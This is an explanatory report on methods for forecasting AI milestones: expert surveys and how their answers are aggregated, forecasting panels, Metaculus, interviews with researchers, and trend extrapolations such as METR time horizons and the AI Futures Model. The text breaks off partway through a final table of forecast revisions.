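The answers about individual tasks are some evidence against physical work being the main reason. The 2023 respondents expected a machine to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, before their date for HLMI. So they did not seem to expect skilled manual work in general to take until the next century, although a few manual jobs could still be much harder than wiring.

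The FAOL question differs from the HLMI question in its definition, its condition and the questions before it, so comparing the two groups shows only the combined effect of these differences. Measuring each effect separately would require randomly assigning respondents to eight versions of the question, one for each combination. A smaller experiment could place the HLMI question after the questions about the four occupations and measure how much later the dates became.

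Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24-year wait for HLMI in the same wave and far from the 93-year wait for FAOL.

The agreement with HLMI is modest evidence at best. A researcher's own area may reach human level long before machines can do every task. On the other hand, 60 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17 percent said the first half, so a projection that assumes a constant rate is probably too late for that area.

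### Example odds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, found a far larger wording effect in a 2023 experiment. According to Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how FRI asked the question. Those who saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

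A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), gives results from an FRI question that it describes as being about human extinction by 2100, without mentioning AI. The post is mainly about another FRI question. The median was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower, when they answered with odds of "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The two versions differed in both the answer format and the examples, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from each.

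An FRI researcher who works on the panel replied to the post in a personal capacity. The researcher accepted that wording matters in surveys, but argued that the experiment exposed a separate problem with measuring very small probabilities.

That distinction matters for forecast dates because most of the answers behind them are not tiny probabilities. People given the fixed-probabilities format never state a chance below 10 percent, though people given the fixed-years format sometimes do, as with the median answer of 2 percent for FAOL within 20 years. If example odds turned every such answer into one in a million, the average probability for that year would fall by no more than two percentage points, and the 50 percent date would hardly change. The experiment gives more reason to distrust a claim that some milestone has a 1 percent chance of arriving next year than to distrust the forecast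 dates.

Researchers could test whether examples also shift the dates people forecast by telling some respondents how long earlier technologies took to arrive, which FRI's experiment did not do. Examples don't always have much effect. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and gave half the respondents an additional example of such research, on bias in AI systems. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.56).

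### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues turn each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability into a curve by fitting a gamma distribution. They choose the distribution's two parameters, shape and scale, to minimize the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two of the points exactly, but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that when the curve fits badly, it tends to match two points well and miss the 10 or 90 percent point by a wide margin. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. The squared error is small, but the curve turns a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait into one in several thousand. He informally estimated that more than 15 percent of the fits were extremely poor.

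Curve fitting also produces dates that respondents never considered. The published FAOL curve reaches 50 percent 93 years after the survey, but the fixed-years questions looked no further than 50 years ahead, and the median answer for that date was 10 percent. For most respondents who were asked those questions, the year when the chance reaches 50 percent comes entirely from extending a curve beyond their last answer.

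Researchers then average the curves. The year in which the mean curve reaches 50 percent generally differs from both the average and the median of the respondents' own 50 percent dates.

A small example with three forecasters shows what averaging does. Each thinks that the chance of arrival is the same every year, which gives an exponential curve, the simplest kind of gamma distribution. If a forecaster's median wait is *m* years, her probability of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2<sup>−t/m</sup>. With median waits of 5, 20 and 100 years, the mean curve is

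F(t) = 1 − (2<sup>−t/5</sup> + 2<sup>−t/20</sup> + 2<sup>−t/100</sup>) / 3

| Forecast | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait of 5 years | 0.8 | 5 | 17 |
| Median wait of 20 years | 3 | 20 | 66 |
| Median wait of 100 years | 15 | 100 | 332 |
| Mean of the three curves | 1.8 | 18 | 175 |

The three forecasters put the probability within 18 years at about 92, 46 and 12 percent, which average 50 percent. The mean curve happens to be close to the middle forecaster's at this point, but it is much more spread out, reaching 10 percent sooner and 90 percent more than a century later.

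The forecasters with extreme views mostly determine the two ends of the mean curve. The forecaster who expects a five-year wait supplies about three-quarters of the probability at the 10 percent point. By the 90 percent point, the other two are almost certain that the milestone has arrived, so the date depends on when the most skeptical forecaster reaches 70 percent. If she changed her answer to "never", the mean curve would reach 50 percent after about 23 years but never reach 90 percent, because it could not rise above two-thirds. The middle forecaster's dates would still be 3, 20 and 66 years.

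An early 10 percent date in the published results may come from a minority who think the milestone is very close, so it does not mean that the typical researcher sees a 10 percent chance of arrival by then. A very late 90 percent date can likewise come from a skeptical minority.

### What other methods would have reported

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with different choices at each step. Replacing the gamma distribution with other standard curves, or with flexible curves that pass through all three points, made very little difference to the aggregate. Using a better measure of fit also made very little difference. Bad fits distort individual forecasts, but most fits were acceptable and the errors largely average out.

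The choice between a mean and a median matters much more. To get a median curve, he took the median of all respondents' probabilities for each year. For HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it. As in the example with three forecasters, this happens because extreme answers in either direction pull the mean but not the median.

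Adamczewski found that respondents' FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 clustered near zero and near 100 percent, with few in between. The published FAOL date of 2116 therefore falls between two groups with nearly opposite answers. The groups may hold opposite views about AI, or they may have understood the question differently. HLMI answers also varied widely, but they did not split so sharply.

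He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities. This method gives more weight to small probabilities. If one forecaster says 10 percent and another says 1 percent, the ordinary mean is 5.5 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is about 3.2 percent. If the second forecaster says 0.1 percent instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05 percent, while the geometric mean falls to about 1 percent. But the method fails on the survey data because so many fitted curves are practically at 0 or 100 percent in any given year that they force the result to one extreme or the other. He could get a usable result only by capping extreme answers, and the choice of cap then largely determined the outcome.

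His most consequential change was to pool the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions with equal weight, treating them as two wordings of one question. The table compares his preferred result, which also uses the median and flexible curves, with his reconstruction of the original method. The reconstruction puts the 50 percent date for FAOL at 2110, six years before the published date.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
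|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves and mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves and mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, flexible curves and median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore support a headline that researchers see a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2047, or one that they see a 20 percent chance by 2048. The 80 percent date for FAOL changes even more, with the pooled analysis putting it more than seven centuries earlier than averaging does. The later date reflects the long tail that averaging preserves and should not be taken as a considered view about the twenty-ninth century.

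Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as very low, and his confidence in pooling the questions as moderate. But if respondents understood "tasks" and "occupations" as different things, the pooled date of 2073 is a compromise between answers to two questions, not a forecast of either milestone. He objects to keeping the questions apart because readers will remember one number anyway and can choose whichever suits them.

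He checked how often this happens by looking at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date, which is earlier, and one gave both.

He prefers to report two points on the curve and the spread of opinion instead of a single median year. In his pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1 and 60 percent. The shaded band on the original charts is far narrower because it shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. A band wide enough to contain 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Some of that spread comes from question wording rather than disagreement, since people who share a belief can give quite different answers if only one of them gets the fixed-years format.

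## Expert panels, forecasting platforms and interviews

AI Impacts draws a new sample of researchers for each wave of its survey, so its forecast dates can change because different people answered. A standing panel avoids most of this problem by asking the same people some of the same questions each time. Its organizers can also ask for written reasons, which may show that two people who gave the same number had different events in mind. Some panels also survey superforecasters for comparison, who have a strong record on other subjects but are usually not AI specialists. If the groups disagree, the organizers can ask what evidence would bring their forecasts closer.

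### Whether automated research would triple the pace of progress

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. It was mainly about how much AI progress might speed up, rather than when AI would be able to do research. Respondents estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

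Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. To compare two models, METR asks how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power of the older one, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold.

The question describes progress at three times the earlier pace, which means cubing the yearly growth factor. If effective compute grew by a factor of *g* each year from 2018 to 2024, it grew by *g*<sup>6</sup> in total. Matching that in two years would take growth by a factor of *g*<sup>3</sup> a year. If *g* were 4, for example, the yearly factor would have to rise from 4 to 64.

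The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. METR also asked both groups to assume that evaluations had shown AI systems outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent and the experts' to 20.5 percent. The gap between the groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, so METR concluded that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of their disagreement about acceleration.

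The experts may have barely changed their forecasts because they already expected AI to reach that level, or because they thought it would make little difference. The superforecasters' answers are easier to interpret, because a person who gives acceleration an 8 percent chance overall, and an 18 percent chance if AI masters month-long projects, can give AI at most a 44 percent chance (8/18) of mastering them. This limit doesn't have to hold for group medians, but the typical superforecaster probably doubted that AI would master such projects in time.

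Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would barely change their forecasts, since many of them already expected such scores by 2027. The groups disagreed more when METR asked them to assume an expert consensus that AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

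The low probabilities partly reflect a tight deadline. Suppose a forecaster expected ordinary progress through 2027 and three times that pace from January 2028. By the end of 2028, she would expect four years' worth of progress in two years, but the question requires six. She would answer "no" even though she expected the kind of acceleration METR was asking about.

The groups disagreed most about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent for every event, and the experts' was above 18 percent. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Their written reasons may explain it. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI)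 had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme outcomes.

There were so few participants that replacing one or two could have noticeably changed the medians. METR chose its eight experts for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. METR says the eight do not represent AI experts in general and calls the results suggestive. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

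### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI also runs a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in the summer of 2025. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey. About once a month, the panel answers a new set of forecasting questions. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The two comparison groups are 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had already taken part in earlier research, and FRI weights their answers to match the US population.

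By the time of the panel's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panelists had written 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. The total variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual averages, so if the experts all came to agree on their central estimates, the overall spread (the standard deviation) would shrink by only about 30 percent.

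The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered AI research and development. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* forecasts several things that might change if AI took over much of this work. One is the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, though a model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030.

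The median expert also gave a 50 percent chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would be worth $10 billion or more each. The superforecasters' median date was a year later. The experts expected people with a year's experience or less to remain about 7 percent of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040, compared with 15 percent in 2019 and 2023. Some panelists attributed the low share to AI and others to the wider economy.

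These forecasts are only indirect evidence about automated research, and none gives a date by which AI will be able to do research. A company could hand most of its research to AI and still hire many people for other work, or it could cut junior hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

### A date for artificial general intelligence

The panel did give a date for AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

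This definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including AI research, law and accounting. If some other occupation proved harder to automate, AI could become better than most AI researchers years before it met the full definition. The definition is easier to meet than that of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than people.

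The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance before 2100, and their median date was 2047.

Because of this condition, 2050 is not the year by which the experts thought AGI was as likely as not to exist. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80 percent gives a rough estimate of the overall chance:

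| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it multiplies the median answers to separate questions, which may come from different people.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also made the panelists the judges, by asking when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. Strictly, a panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will dispute it for a decade should answer 2050. Critics had objected to how FRI reported an earlier question of this kind, and FRI says it revised the wording of its report.

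A question in the same wave about METR's time horizons is closer to AI research. Participants predicted when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. In the 2025 pilot the superforecasters had been more skeptical than the experts, but on this question they expected faster progress. Superforecasters may be more willing to extend a measured trend than to predict that it will suddenly steepen, though these medians alone can't show that.

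FRI reports no earlier answers to the AGI question, so it is unclear from the 2050 date whether the panel's timelines have shortened. FRI did repeat a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists gave probabilities for the levels of the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 is one of the century (such as electricity), and level 9 is one of the millennium (such as agriculture).

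The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first wave and the eighth, about nine months apart. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 percent. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

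Seventy-four percent of respondents stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15 percent rose by more than one level and 11 percent fell by more than one. The same people made both forecasts, so new respondents can't explain the shift, although people who stay on a panel may follow AI more closely than those who leave. Changes in level can't be converted into years, so they can't be compared with the shifts in the AI Impacts dates.

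### Community forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is an online platform where users can submit forecasts and revise them at any time. It combines these into a community median for each question, so the median date can change within days of news. However, its forecasters are self-selected, and the median can change because new users join as well as because existing users change their minds.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) have become common reference points. The second question requires a more capable system. The table shows the community median on several dates, with the 25th and 75th percentiles in brackets where available.

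| Time of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | |
| August 2025 | | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| Late October 2025 | | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| 2026, exact date uncertain | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
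| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved more than three years later in about eight months of 2025. The late October 2025 date was still much earlier than the median of 2040 in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched. The number of forecasters on this question grew from 1,499 in February 2025 to 1,741 in August, and newcomers may account for some of the change.

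The two readings from 2026 differ by about a year for weakly general AI and almost two years for general AI, and it isn't certain which came first. In both, the forecast date for general AI is earlier than in October 2025, but the date for weakly general AI is later than in July 2025, so the community's two timelines did not simply move together.

The meaning of these dates depends on the rules for resolving the questions. To count as weakly general AI, a single system must pass several tests, including SAT mathematics questions, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. It must also be able to explain what it is doing. Critics point out that a developer might be able to train an existing model on each of these tasks, and that the model could then pass without being able to do research.

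The rules for general AI are harder to meet, but they don't directly test research ability. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market with the same rules, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which human judges try to expose it as a machine. Participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. An AI that could run a company's whole research program might fail this test because it admitted to being an AI.

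Both Metaculus questions also require a public announcement of the system. If a company built an automated researcher and kept it secret, neither question could resolve until the company announced it. LEAP's definition has a similar limitation because it requires AGI to be commercially available. Some readers suspect that many Metaculus users forecast the arrival of AGI as they personally define it and pay little attention to the detailed rules.

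Combining Metaculus forecasts from different questions can give odd results. In October 2025 the median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 32.8 months. Adding this to the July 2025 median for weakly general AI gives early 2030 for superintelligence, more than three years before the October median for general AI. Forecasters need not have expected superintelligence to come first, because adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total, and only 332 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,800 for general AI.

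### Interviews with researchers

Interviews are less useful for estimating a date, but interviewers can ask people what they think would have to happen first. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

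Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI gets better at programming, then takes on parts of research under human direction, and finally carries out whole projects. Fifteen distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

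Researchers at the AI companies mostly thought that incremental improvements would lead to automated research. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome, although one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, while one academic said that raising the subject could make a person look like a crackpot.

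The participants offered several explanations for this split. Company researchers said that, from inside the labs, they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of failed promises about AI. Some participants pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress often leave universities for AI companies, and skeptics noted that the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. The interviews cannot show whether working at an AI company changes people's views or whether the companies attract people who already hold those views.

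Field and colleagues' method may also have made the split look clearer than it was. They used Claude to classify participants' positions for their charts from anonymized transcripts. Their example prompt included each participant's type of employer, so knowing whether someone worked at a company or a university could have influenced Claude's classifications. The first author alone developed the themes used in the rest of the analysis, and nobody measured whether a second person would have classified the interviews the same way.

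The people who disagreed could not all be sorted into those with early dates and those with late ones. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, but expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to do pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model) within one or two years. Finding them would be a milestone in AI research, but a much easier one to reach than replacing researchers.

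A researcher at an AI company suggested putting the trend in time horizons "on a calendar". He assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate would keep doubling every four months, and estimated that it would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings. That would take 20 months, until about spring 2027. His estimate was for software tasks and did not cover choosing experiments.

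Participants also disagreed about whether companies would release AI that could meaningfully speed up research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it for their own use and a fifth expected public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. If companies do keep such AI to themselves, Metaculus and LEAP could both record its arrival late.

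Field and colleagues recruited seven people through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which widened the range of opinions. Because they did not try to find a typical sample of researchers, their results cannot show how common each opinion is, particularly among academics who have never thought about the subject.

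### AI safety leaders and the effect of selection

A survey in February 2026 went to attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy. They used the same test as the AI Impacts surveys for whether a job is automatable.

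Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AGI, and the median answer was 2033. Twenty-two percent named 2030 or earlier, and 73 percent named 2035 or earlier. Among the 48 who also gave a year for a 25 percent chance, the median was 2030. Several said that including physical work had made their dates later, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer-based jobs alone.

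The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. This range shows how much the leaders' central estimates differed, not how sure each leader was of the date. A respondent who answered 2033 might have thought that 2028 or 2060 was also quite possible. LEAP's range of 2039 to 2065 describes the uncertainty of a typical expert, so comparing the two ranges does not show which group was more confident.

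How the organizers found these respondents probably made the dates earlier, because people who think AGI is a long way off have less reason to spend their careers on its dangers. One critic also complained that the organizers had selected attendees partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of views. An organizer accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

Selection also affects the other groups, but in different ways. FRI looks for distinguished experts, Metaculus attracts people who enjoy forecasting, and Field and colleagues mostly found people who already had a connection with the subject. Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy on mainly geopolitical questions, and Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did.

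People who don't work in AI safety can also forecast early dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a September 2026 survey in which most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years. These respondents have different careers and incentives from the summit's attendees, but "AGI-like" is vague enough that the two groups may have imagined quite different systems.

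The summit's median of 2033 is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median of 2050, but the two groups answered different questions, so the summit's attendees were not necessarily that much more optimistic about AI capabilities. The summit's definition includes physical jobs but allows AI to fail at almost 10 percent of all roles, while LEAP's excludes physical work but requires success in every remaining occupation. LEAP's date also depends on most of its panelists agreeing that AGI exists and on AGI arriving before 2100.

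## Forecasts from models and measured trends

Modellers take something measurable, such as the length of task that AI systems can complete, and extend its trend until it reaches a level that they equate with a milestone such as automated research. Anyone who doubts the result can change an assumption and redo the calculation, which isn't possible with a date given by a survey respondent or panelist. But choosing the level still takes judgment, and that choice can move the date by years.

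New data can also change a forecast quickly. Between August and November 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR's study of a single company.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, regardless of how long the AI takes. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR's researchers combined tasks from three benchmarks. The shortest take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

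In METR's original study, the time horizon doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

A forecaster can estimate the time until the horizon reaches a target by multiplying the doubling time by log<sub>2</sub>(target ÷ current horizon). METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found that it could work for "at least" 16 hours, according to a text by Anthropic that the Chinese site 53AI reposted. To get from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours, the horizon has to grow 10.4-fold, or 3.4 doublings, which takes about 13.5 months if each doubling takes four months.

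The table also includes a working year of 2,000 hours and a stricter success rate. According to Naam, the same model's horizon is four hours at 80 percent success.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | working month | 13.5 months (spring 2027) | 24 months (early 2028) |
| 16 hours at 50% success | working year | 28 months (mid-2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |
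| 4 hours at 80% success | working month | 21.5 months (end of 2027) | 38 months (spring 2029) |
| 4 hours at 80% success | working year | 36 months (early 2029) | 63 months (mid-2031) |

These dates are more than four years apart, although they all describe the same AI model and assume steady exponential growth. Choosing a working year instead of a working month adds 14 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. Requiring 80 percent success adds another 8 and 14 months, respectively. The success rate can matter even more for other models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. This difference is 3.4 doublings, or nearly 14 months at the faster rate.

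The 16-hour starting point is a minimum, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model further. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date calculated from the 16-hour figure should be one doubling time earlier.

It is also unclear what time horizon would show that AI can automate research. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues said they were relying less on time horizons partly because they did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A company can use a system that fails half the time if its staff can easily check the output, but a system that runs year-long projects unattended would have to be far more reliable.

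Lifland and colleagues' other reason was that forecasters strongly disagree about whether the doublings will get shorter as AI improves. A small assumption about this can affect a forecast more than the measurements do. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10 percent less time than the last, the time horizon grows from 16 hours to a working year in about 21 months instead of 28, and becomes infinite after 40 months.

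Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the AI's tools. The task lengths he derives from benchmark scores are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, partly because an expert who knows a project can finish a task much faster than a skilled newcomer.

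A constant 33-fold gap would delay the dates by five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate, without changing the trend. Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, the gap will keep growing and no fixed delay will correct the forecast. But four months at one company is a short record, and researchers may give AI different kinds of tasks as it improves.

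### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project built a model of the research process. In the model, AI first automates coding and then acquires research taste (skill in choosing experiments), and both speed up further progress. The model measures capability in effective compute.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used three methods to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be. The methods extrapolate time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the methods, and the group gives most weight to uplift.

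A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no speedup, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. If *U* is the current uplift, *U*<sub>AC</sub> the uplift at which an automated coder exists and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U*<sub>AC</sub> − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings, which would take about 21 months from August 2026. The table changes one estimate at a time.

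| Assumption | Wait | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three medians | 21 months | spring 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | late 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | spring 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | spring 2030 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. This small effect is the main attraction of the uplift method, because nobody can observe the required uplift. The forecast depends much more on the current uplift, which people can observe in principle, but the available measurements disagree.

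The highest figures come from Anthropic's staff. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that in February 2026 the company's researchers gave a median estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview, the geometric mean of the estimates was four times. Todd doubts that the gains are so large, because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

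In a February update, METR (2026) called the data from its latest productivity experiment an unreliable signal. Many developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the people whom AI helps most. Task times were also hard to record when a developer ran several AI agents at once. Kokotajlo took his lowest plausible uplift, 1.04, from METR's experimental results, which ranged from 1.04 to 1.2.

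Self-reports could still show how fast uplift is growing if people exaggerate by about the same amount each time. In the Anthropic surveys that Lifland and colleagues used, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

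A broader survey, published by METR (2026) in May, gives a slower rate. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 in March 2027. The past figures imply that the gain above 1 doubled in about seven months, and the expected figure implies a doubling time of about 20 months. The two surveys need not agree, because this one measured value rather than coding speed and not all of its respondents worked at leading AI companies. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the earlier evidence of exaggeration.

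The model's second stage depends more on judgment. Each forecaster estimates how quickly AI's research taste improves as its general capability rises, and how much more the best human researcher's taste is worth than the median researcher's. Lifland raised both estimates in August after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, which was preparing a test of research taste. The results suggested that Claude Opus 5 was about as good as expert humans on tasks with verifiable answers.

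Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by contrast, reports large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals for research and engineering. Both findings could be true, since a task with a verifiable answer doesn't require choosing a goal.

In the model's final stage, automation makes effective compute grow faster. In August, Lifland and colleagues added a delay for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. They still leave out AI's contribution to designing and making chips, which would speed up takeoff, and they assume that data improves in step with algorithms, which may be too optimistic.

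| Input to the model | How the forecasters get it |
|---|---|
| General capability and its recent growth | Benchmark scores |
| Revenue of the leading AI company | Measured, with a judgment about how fast growth will slow |
| Current coding uplift and its doubling time | Staff surveys and experiments, adjusted by judgment |
| Uplift, revenue or time horizon of an automated coder | Judgment |
| Growth of research taste | Judgment, with some early test results |
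| Weight on each method | Judgment |

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that the three methods gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the parameters before calculating the results, but he chose all of them himself, so they could all reflect his general expectations about AI. The group acknowledges that its members might have picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

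The forecasters also adjust the model's output. For example, it gave Brendan Halstead a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent.

### The revisions before November 2026

The group moved its published forecasts to later dates in 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. The milestones also changed, so the table lists each milestone with its own date.

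| Time of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | early 2028 in the *AI 2027* scenario | Coding agents speed up research in 2027 |
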